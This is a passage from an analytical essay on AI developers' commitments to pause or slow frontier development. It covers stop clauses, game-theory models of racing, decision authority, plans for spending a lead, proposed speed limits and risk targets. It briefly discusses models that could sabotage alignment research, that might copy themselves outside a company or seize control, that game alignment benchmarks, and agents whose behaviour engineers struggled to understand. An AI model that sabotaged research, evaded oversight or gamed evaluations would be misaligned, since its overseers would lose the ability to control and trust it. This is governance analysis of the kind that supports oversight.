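- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
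- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither clause applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and it is the one Anthropic describes when explaining why it cannot pause alone. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The required evidence also makes the clauses hard to trigger, because neither obliges Anthropic to wait if it is unsure how good its rivals' safeguards are.

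Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment. OpenAI therefore needs evidence to relax its requirements, while Anthropic needs evidence before its clauses bind it. OpenAI's default is better, but its clause mainly concerns the safeguards on a release and does not promise a halt to training.

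### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model while its risk remained Critical, the level above High, after safeguards. Under version 2, OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards that level requires. This is still a stop rule, but OpenAI sets the standard for resuming and so decides how hard it is to meet.

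Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" its deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. By February 2025, the company had changed this to say that its response "may involve" a pause, and it has since removed the clause. Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, prescribed "Stop" for a critical risk that Meta could not mitigate. In its 2026 framework, Meta replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations". The old wording covered cases in which mitigations were not enough, although they may be enough for some critical risks.

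The Future of Life Institute concludes that all four companies have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite competitors as a reason. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks generally. In its analysis of Anthropic's change, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

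Competitor-contingent clauses can reward a race to the bottom because a careless developer releases its rivals from their promises, and each rival that takes advantage of this gives the others another excuse. Anthropic instead fears that a careful developer that drops out would leave the race to careless ones. A simple model helps show when each concern is justified.

### Two invented games

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each company gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue, and a company that stops alone gets 0. In each cell, A's payoff comes first. In this game, a company that races alone gets 2:

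| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to stop, A prefers to stop too, because stopping is worth 3 to A and continuing is worth 2. If A expects B to continue, A prefers to continue, because continuing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. It is stable for both to stop or for both to continue, so the companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p to A and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A does better by stopping if p is more than one half. A therefore has reason to stop if it trusts B enough to do the same, and B can build that trust by making a clear promise and keeping it.

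Now suppose that a company that races alone gets 4:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will stop has even more to gain from racing.

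Verification and enforcement can change this. Suppose the companies agree to stop, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that secretly continues, and the penalty reduces that company's payoff by 3. The expected penalty is 1.5, so the expected payoff from racing alone falls to 2.5, below the 3 from keeping the agreement. The agreement needs both inspections that can detect cheating and a penalty for it.

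Companies sometimes cooperate without penalties because they expect to deal with each other again. If they chose each year whether to stop, and one betrayal ended cooperation for good, stopping would be each company's better choice even with a prize of 4, provided it valued a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. But this reasoning fails if racing alone for a year could produce a superintelligence, because the winner might not need its rivals' cooperation afterwards.

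Which game the companies are playing depends largely on what they believe about the danger. A chief executive who thinks a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably kill everyone has little reason to want to win, so a payoff of 2 for racing alone may be too high. Another who expects to control it might put that payoff far above 4. A single company led by someone with the second view is enough to keep the race going. If A would get 2 from racing alone and B would get 4, B will continue, and A's best response is to continue too.

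Anthropic's argument against an unconditional pause is strongest when a rival sees a large prize, because the pause would not change that rival's choice. In the game where trust is enough for both companies to stop, dropping the promise does more damage because rivals become less likely to expect Anthropic to stop. The worst clause in that game requires a company to stop only after everyone else is safe. If both companies adopted it, each could wait for the other forever without breaking its word. A better clause would require the developer to stop unless it published evidence that a rival had passed the same threshold without adequate safeguards.

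The tables also assume that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. Amodei disputes this. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If such benefits raised the payoff from stopping alone above 1, a company in the game where trust is enough should stop whatever its rival did. But a company gives up much less to attract recruits with good practices than it would by forgoing a generation of models, so this is weak evidence about a long pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence, since Anthropic is racing there too.

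The models omit that there are more than two developers and that developers can slow down without stopping. They count only the companies' payoffs, though most of the people at risk have no stake in who wins. A joint pause would also need its own trigger, its own condition for lifting it, and someone to judge when each is met. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they could support pauses, but the Future of Life Institute found that these terms were undefined.

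### A threshold and a delay

Anthropic had a chance to show how its new policy works in November 2026, when AI progress approached the company's threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed when the pace of progress doubles, so that AI improves as much in one year as it otherwise would have in two. In July, Anthropic had clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, however much the company relied on AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

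An outside evaluation, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That is too close to a doubling to settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

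On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this is compatible with an Anthropic report dated 9 November, which says that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed the threshold by itself. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company admitted in an earlier amendment that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened.

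Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast, since it might have noticed too late if it had waited for a model that clearly qualified. But crossing this threshold only commits Anthropic to the safety tasks described earlier and does not by itself require a pause.

On 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new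 frontier models.

Anthropic's six-week slowdown is good evidence that a leading developer can slow down without an agreement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic had only just listed its shares. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months before that, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

The delay has a clear action but lacks most of the other parts of a stop rule. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it, so nobody can tell what would cause another delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, but it has not published a standard for satisfactory progress. Outsiders therefore could not tell from its announcement whether the company had kept to its own standard or lowered it in December.

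The 14-day wait is more like a rule because anyone inside the company can count the days. It is probably too short. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's engineers took more than a month to understand what their agents were doing, so a model with the same problem could get through the 14-day wait before anyone knew.

### Who can say no inside each company

A good trigger is useless if the person who sees it can only report it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while this can still change the outcome. They ask every developer to name who can order a stop to training or deployment, rather than only recommend one.

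At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board can normally replace a chief executive, and the trust can appoint board members, but using these powers is a slow way to stop a training run.

The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' systems make the danger unavoidable. This requirement is valuable because that argument is tempting and could justify almost anything. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the argument played a large enough part to need approval. It would be safer to let the trust decide that.

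OpenAI's leadership can override the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. OpenAI could defend it on the grounds that someone has to make the final decision. The board has been able to reverse leadership's safety decisions since the first framework, but it can reverse only those it hears about in time. If leadership had to publish each override, or wait for the board to confirm it, the group's objections would carry more weight even if it had no veto.

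The Future of Life Institute found larger gaps elsewhere. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish who has the authority to make these decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. Meta has a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing, but the Institute says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee who fears legal action is less likely to report a problem to whoever could stop the project. At xAI, crossing a threshold leads to no set decision about deployment.

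### The test in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that would make such arrangements easier to check. A company must name the person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement takes effect, provide a number that others can measure, and identify a stop that it has used or has tested in front of independent observers. If it has done neither, it should say so. The number could be a count of the decisions the company recorded, those that people challenged, and those that changed as a result. Changed decisions are more informative than stops, because a company that listens to objections early should rarely need an emergency halt.

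Anthropic comes closest to passing. Amodei put his name to the delay, gave dates and durations, and reported a stop that the company had used. But its policy assigns decisions to two offices instead of naming people, and the figure of 18,000 repaired security issues doesn't show how often anyone objected to a decision or changed one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would struggle to meet the first requirement, because their published rules don't name a person who could stop a project against the executives' wishes.

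A named decision-maker could become a scapegoat for failures that many people caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want any review to judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, as well as the outcome. If only the outcome counted, a cautious executive might avoid every difficult decision, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They also want an outside supervisor to keep objectors' names confidential, so that junior staff can speak up safely.

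A developer can pass this test without losing much ground to its rivals. Publishing who can halt a training run does not slow the run down or reveal how the model works, so Anthropic's reason for not pausing unilaterally does not apply. A drill would set the developer back a little more. An outside observer could, without warning, ask the named person to halt a real training run and measure how long every machine takes to stop.

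## How much time a plan assumes, and where the time comes from

A developer that stops has to use the time for research before it can safely continue. Existential-safety plans differ mainly in how much time they assume is left before someone builds superintelligence, and in who provides that time. Governments could provide years by making all developers slow down together. A company acting alone can provide little more time than its lead over the next developer.

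### The lettered plans

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans by how much political will there is to reduce the risk:

- **Plan A:** Governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
- **Plan B:** There is no such agreement, but the US government makes its companies' lead a national security priority and gains one to three years for safety work.
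- **Plan C:** Governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend much of its own lead, perhaps two to nine months, on safety.
- **Plan D:** The leading company will not spend much of its lead, so a small group of worried employees does what it can with little time or support.

These plans depend on circumstances that no company controls, so a company can't choose Plan A by itself. It can, however, lobby for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. The choice of plan also affects which research is worth starting, since a method that needs three years of experiments can't help a company with a four-month lead.

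Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed version of Plan A. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, which leaves much less to gain from racing. Each country also becomes able to destroy the other's AI computing power, a situation called "mutually assured compute destruction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

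The launch note for *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, only delay it until the world is ready. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth, and that a plan stated only in general terms is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. The scenario's detail is a real advantage, but it does not make it more likely that two rival governments will want the deal it describes and keep it for ten years, which is the scenario's main assumption.

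The AI Futures Project would also accept Plan S, a stricter international agreement to halt dangerous development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland recommends the AI Futures Project's Plan B, in which American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing, while their government tries to slow China down.

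Lifland prefers an international deal because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the US lead over China is far shorter than that. In his first pacing essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. American companies and their government might be able to provide enough time without China if Amodei is right, but not if Lifland is. Nobody can settle this yet because researchers do not know what a solution to alignment would involve, so they cannot say how far away it is.

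### Alexander's two plans

The blogger Scott Alexander reduced the choices to two in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), a post from October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's Plan A covers every plan aimed at a global pause, and his Plan C covers everything else. Alexander considers Plan A better but unlikely, so he expects a large share of good outcomes to come from Plan C.

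Alexander also thinks that preparing for one plan can harm the other. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for verifying a deal. Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously to be at the front of the race, and they would lose that position if they stopped alone. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks many of the disputed actions help both plans, and that reasonable efforts to get companies to stop would probably help even Plan C.

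The two-way grouping is useful for asking whether to rely on a global pause, but it combines plans that assume very different amounts of time. Greenblatt's Plan B and Plan D both fall under Alexander's Plan C, although Plan B might provide three years and Plan D almost none. The grouping also has no clear place for an agreement among a few companies. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander has since written that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to "work out a pause among themselves".

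In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Alexander's Plan C is effectively the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly so that they have it before the bad side does. The one important difference is that under Plan C the leader is supposed to stop and spend its lead on safety. But outsiders can't observe that difference until the leader is due to stop, and by then they may have no way to make it stop.

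### Burning the lead

Spending a lead in this way is known as burning the lead. It has four steps:

1. The developer advances as fast as it can to the most capable AI system it can still control.
2. It pauses work on more capable systems.
3. It spends its lead on alignment research, with the controlled system doing much of the work.
4. It builds the more capable system before a less careful rival does.

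The developer waits until the first step is complete because a more capable system can do more research per day, and because that system's failures should more closely resemble those of its successors. But the developer then has to recognise the limit of its control before passing it. If it overestimates the limit, it will pause with a system that can already sabotage the research.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of the lead. Suppose alignment research takes four months, and the developer needs another month to train and test the more capable system before its rival catches up.

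| Lead | Time left for research | Share of the research completed |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Five months | All of it, with a month to spare |
| Two months | One month | A quarter |
| Three weeks | None | None |

With a two-month lead, the developer would succeed only if the research went four times as fast as expected. With a three-week lead, faster research would not help, because the developer would not have time to build the next system before its rival did.

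Leads also shrink as AI speeds up research. If rivals start to progress twice as fast, they close a six-month lead in three months, which leaves two months for research that takes four. The developer finishes just in time if its alignment research goes twice as fast too. In general, if rivals speed up by a factor of r and alignment research by a factor of s, a lead of L months is enough when

L/r − 1 ≥ 4/s

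A developer gains little from AI that speeds up its alignment research if similar AI speeds up its rivals by as much or more.

The four-month figure matters as much as the lead. Five months of research is less than half of Amodei's "extra year", and about 8% of a five-year programme, if that is what Lifland's "many years" means. But Greenblatt thought AI systems would probably manage the later risks with a lead of perhaps a month, provided that the first systems were not scheming. People who agree about the size of the lead can therefore disagree about whether using it up would work.

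In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead and some market power to take costly measures that reduce risk, such as more monitoring or delays in risky situations. If the leading companies paused now, he writes, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. This is a good reason not to waste a lead, but it doesn't show that any company will have a large enough lead when it needs one.

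The biggest weakness is the last step, in which the pause ends when a rival is about to catch up, whether or not the research has succeeded. A developer that had found no way to align the next system would build it anyway, assuming it would do less harm than its rival would. Under a stop rule, the developer would need evidence of safety before resuming.

### A critic's account of Anthropic's strategy

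*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. On this reading, the company then intends to use up its lead by pausing for alignment research, and finally to "gamble on a pivotal act", meaning a decisive use of AI that would permanently change the situation, for example by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI.

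CA23 calls this Anthropic's "revealed" strategy, meaning that a critic has inferred it from the company's behaviour and Anthropic has not presented it as its plan. A day after the post, Amodei wrote that the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Anthropic's safety policy gives CA23's reading some support. One clause requires the company to delay a dangerous model while it has a significant lead and lets it proceed once that lead is gone, which is close to the second and fourth steps above. The six-week pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is evidence against that reading, because a company determined to save its whole lead for later would not have given up any of it so soon. But the delay may have used up very little of the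 lead. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but lists several points in its favour. It is one of very few fully laid-out plans for making humanity permanently safe from AI, and it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. Anthropic's models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy, and the company has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices.

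The points about influence and competitors are the most persuasive, because they would hold even if Anthropic never had a lead to use up. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and he concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. The point about negligible risk does little to support Anthropic's case, because its own researchers don't think the risk is negligible.

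CA23 also mentions the argument that Anthropic might be justified in accumulating power because people today are not very moral. Almost any group with a high opinion of itself could use this argument. The argument would also make it more important that someone outside Anthropic could remove the people in charge.

CA23's most damaging objection is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, which would leave no time for research in the example above. Amodei has said that the US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That allows for a longer lead but still leaves little room for error. If CA23 has described the strategy correctly, Anthropic needs either a much larger lead or an agreement that its rivals will pause too.

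### A pause by agreement

In a comment quoted in Stephen Downes's discussion of Amodei's essay, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

This is a reasonable argument for an agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive gave conditional support for a pause in mid-2026, but this did little to bring about an agreement. Because the terms were undefined, none of the companies could tell what it would have to do or what its rivals would have to do first, so each could keep supporting a pause while waiting for the others to start.

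*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company start a pause by announcing that it has stopped all frontier training, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It could start with a definition of the pause that suits its own teams, then work with other companies and governments to strengthen that definition. If others did not pause in response, the company would resume training.

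This proposal answers much of Decker's objection because it limits what the company can lose. If a company with a two-month lead pauses for a month and nobody follows, it still has about a month of its lead left. Its rivals would also have to explain why they had refused to pause.

Irving himself points out that a company that pauses conditionally has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others are responding, and companies are not used to acting on such evidence. The company could make the decision easier by setting the terms in advance. For example, it might promise to resume after 60 days unless two named rivals had stopped frontier training and let inspectors confirm it. The rivals would then know what they had to do to keep the pause going.

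### Amodei's two pacing essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes slowing AI development without halting training. The slower pace would give companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to teach researchers much about the danger. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that extra time would be far more useful with today's models.

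His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

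Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other steps have also progressed somewhat. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar measures across the industry, and that the White House has begun work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Embedded evaluators make a slowdown easier to trust, because rivals would not have to take a company's word for it, but they do not slow anything down themselves. The September essay was weaker on the slowdown itself, since it gave no measure of how fast was too fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader benefits if everyone slows down in step, so rivals have some reason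 to distrust the proposal even if Amodei is sincere. This makes it more important that someone other than Anthropic sets the pace.

Anthropic took a while to turn the idea into policy. In October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas in the essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to put them into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

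Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. It outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under this law, the government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined process, so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

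The speed limit targets what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may become possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to do. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

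This rule is easier to check than a general promise to go slowly, because inspectors can look for a particular model in a particular kind of work. It also favours safety, since only capability researchers would have to keep working with the old model, while alignment researchers could use the new one immediately. A company could try to evade the rule by dividing a large improvement into many steps, each too small to make a model "significantly" more capable, so the agency would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

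Under the fifth principle, the government would block models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects its judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He is more optimistic than Amodei about limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research and development. An inspector could check such a limit without deciding whether a model is safe, but the limit would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

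Amodei also wants to gain time by holding China back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Restrictions on China could lengthen the American lead, but Lifland's estimate implies they would have to lengthen it by years.

### How much time the speed limit gains

Lifland has estimated the effect of a waiting period with a model of AI progress. He looks at two milestones. One is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. The other is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar jobs. These are his median estimates for a wait that applies until each milestone:

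| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, the proposed law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. They are also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, the delay is well short of Amodei's extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a company would have to hold back each new model for about seven months to push the second milestone back by a year. The proposed agency could require that, but Amodei hasn't suggested it.

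Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation about Anthropic's rule. If reaching a system that nobody can stop takes six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. This figure is also generous, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

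The comparison is apt if the company has no idea where the edge is, but less so if it learns something useful about each model during the 14-day wait, because it could then work out when to stop. Lifland considers Anthropic's rule worthwhile partly as practice for longer waits. Investors did not seem to find it costly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, which included the six-week pretraining delay.

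### OpenAI's response

On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed the agreed limits on AI capability described earlier. Amodei's speed limit ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, whereas OpenAI's limits would end only when developers had shown it was safe to continue. OpenAI's proposal is therefore better suited to a problem that might take much longer than expected to solve. But nobody could apply it yet, because OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be.

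The table sets out the terms of each proposal, with Irving's for comparison.

| Proposal | What triggers the slowdown | Who verifies it | What ends it | What the company does without waiting for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company endorsements, mid-2026 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | Capabilities outrunning safety work, with no stated measure | Embedded evaluators | Not stated | Admits embedded evaluators |
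| Amodei's speed limit, November | A significantly more capable model | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | Waits 14 days |
| OpenAI, November | An agreed limit on capability | Left open | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Says it will withhold scaling "as needed" |
| Irving | One company's decision to go first | The company at first, with others invited to strengthen the terms | Rivals' failure to follow | Stops frontier training |

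### Pressure from employees

Employees of the frontier companies have also addressed the question in an open letter. Mowshowitz links to it at the start of his response to Amodei's second essay, and asks what pacing the frontier means and what concrete steps it requires. An open letter can't halt a training run, but companies have reason to listen because the researchers who sign one are hard to replace.

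Some employees want to go further than their leaders have proposed. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the strongest models their companies use internally would be safe to release. They are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

These options differ greatly in how much time they gain. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse and makes it harder for rivals to learn from it. But the company could still use the model to build its successor, so superintelligence might arrive just as soon, and fewer outsiders would know how close it was. Keeping the model internal gains time only if the company also restricts what the model may work on, as Anthropic's 14-day rule briefly does.

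## What evidence would show that a plan is adequate

Extra time is useful only if a developer can tell when it has become safe to continue. That requires a standard for how small the risk should be and good evidence that the risk is that small.

### A numerical target

In *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, Davies reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants proof that AI companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Russell says this is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He wrote that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

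Some nuclear safety targets are much looser than Russell's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks are one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. But a reactor accident can't kill everyone. Russell's limit of a one in a hundred million chance per year is not excessive, because if losing control of AI killed all eight billion people, that chance would still amount to 80 expected deaths a year.

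Evan Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, has to become an annual figure before anyone can compare it with this target. If the risk is r in every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% a year. This is roughly a million times Russell's target, and developers would have to halve the risk twenty times in a row to close the gap.

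The constant rate is a simplification, because most of the danger probably falls in the years when somebody builds a system that people cannot control. Hubinger was also estimating the risk from all AI, not from Anthropic alone. If five developers contributed equally and independently, each would account for about 0.21% a year, which is still about 210,000 times the target. Russell's wording is a little unfair, since such figures are usually the opinions of executives and researchers rather than the results of company risk assessments.

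Using a nuclear standard makes little difference to the result. British safety regulators generally treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable when it is imposed on members of the public. Even if Hubinger's estimate were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed that limit.

### Probabilities for events that have never happened

People who want AI companies to calculate the risk often cite the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, in a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this could not happen. In a fuller calculation in a 1946 report, Teller and two other physicists found that the hot gas would always lose more energy as radiation than the fusing nitrogen would release, so the reaction would die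 out.

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Max Tegmark, who worked on the oversight games described earlier, has named the probability of losing control in a race to AGI the "Compton constant". Bethe disputed Buck's account, insisting that nobody had worked with a probability because the calculation ruled the reaction out.

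The comparison also has a technical weakness, because the physicists knew which reaction they feared and had equations for it, whereas nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would want. This does little to help the companies' case, since a risk can be large even if nobody can calculate it.

Like AI developers, reactor engineers have never seen most of the accidents they worry about. They estimate how often each pump, valve and operator fails, combine the figures, and check the result against experience. At least five power reactors have suffered core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark. AI developers lack both the failure rates and the operating experience to do the same. As a rule of thumb, n years without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below 3/n,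 so a developer relying on its record would need about 300 million years without a failure to show that the annual risk is below one in a hundred million.

A developer could instead argue from theory, but then it has to allow for mistakes in the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If the argument is flawed with probability f, and the risk is r when the argument is sound and q when it is flawed, then

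total risk = (1 − f) × r + f × q

Suppose a strong argument implies that r is zero but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then one in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's target. Experts make such mistakes. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

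Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, also doubts precise figures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce systems that could overpower humanity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on them.

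Evidence this weak can still count against a plan. If a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic puts the risk above 10%, nobody needs a precise estimate to see that the industry is far from Russell's target of one in a hundred million. But no estimate anyone could produce today would show that a plan meets that target, so the argument for a plan has to rest on reasons that other people can examine.

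### One claim and three arguments for it

A safety case contains a claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for aircraft, cars, healthcare and tall buildings.

Suppose a developer claims that while it uses a certain model in its research, the model will not copy itself to a computer outside the company. The developer could defend this claim with any of the three arguments that Stelling and colleagues describe: inability, safeguards or trust.

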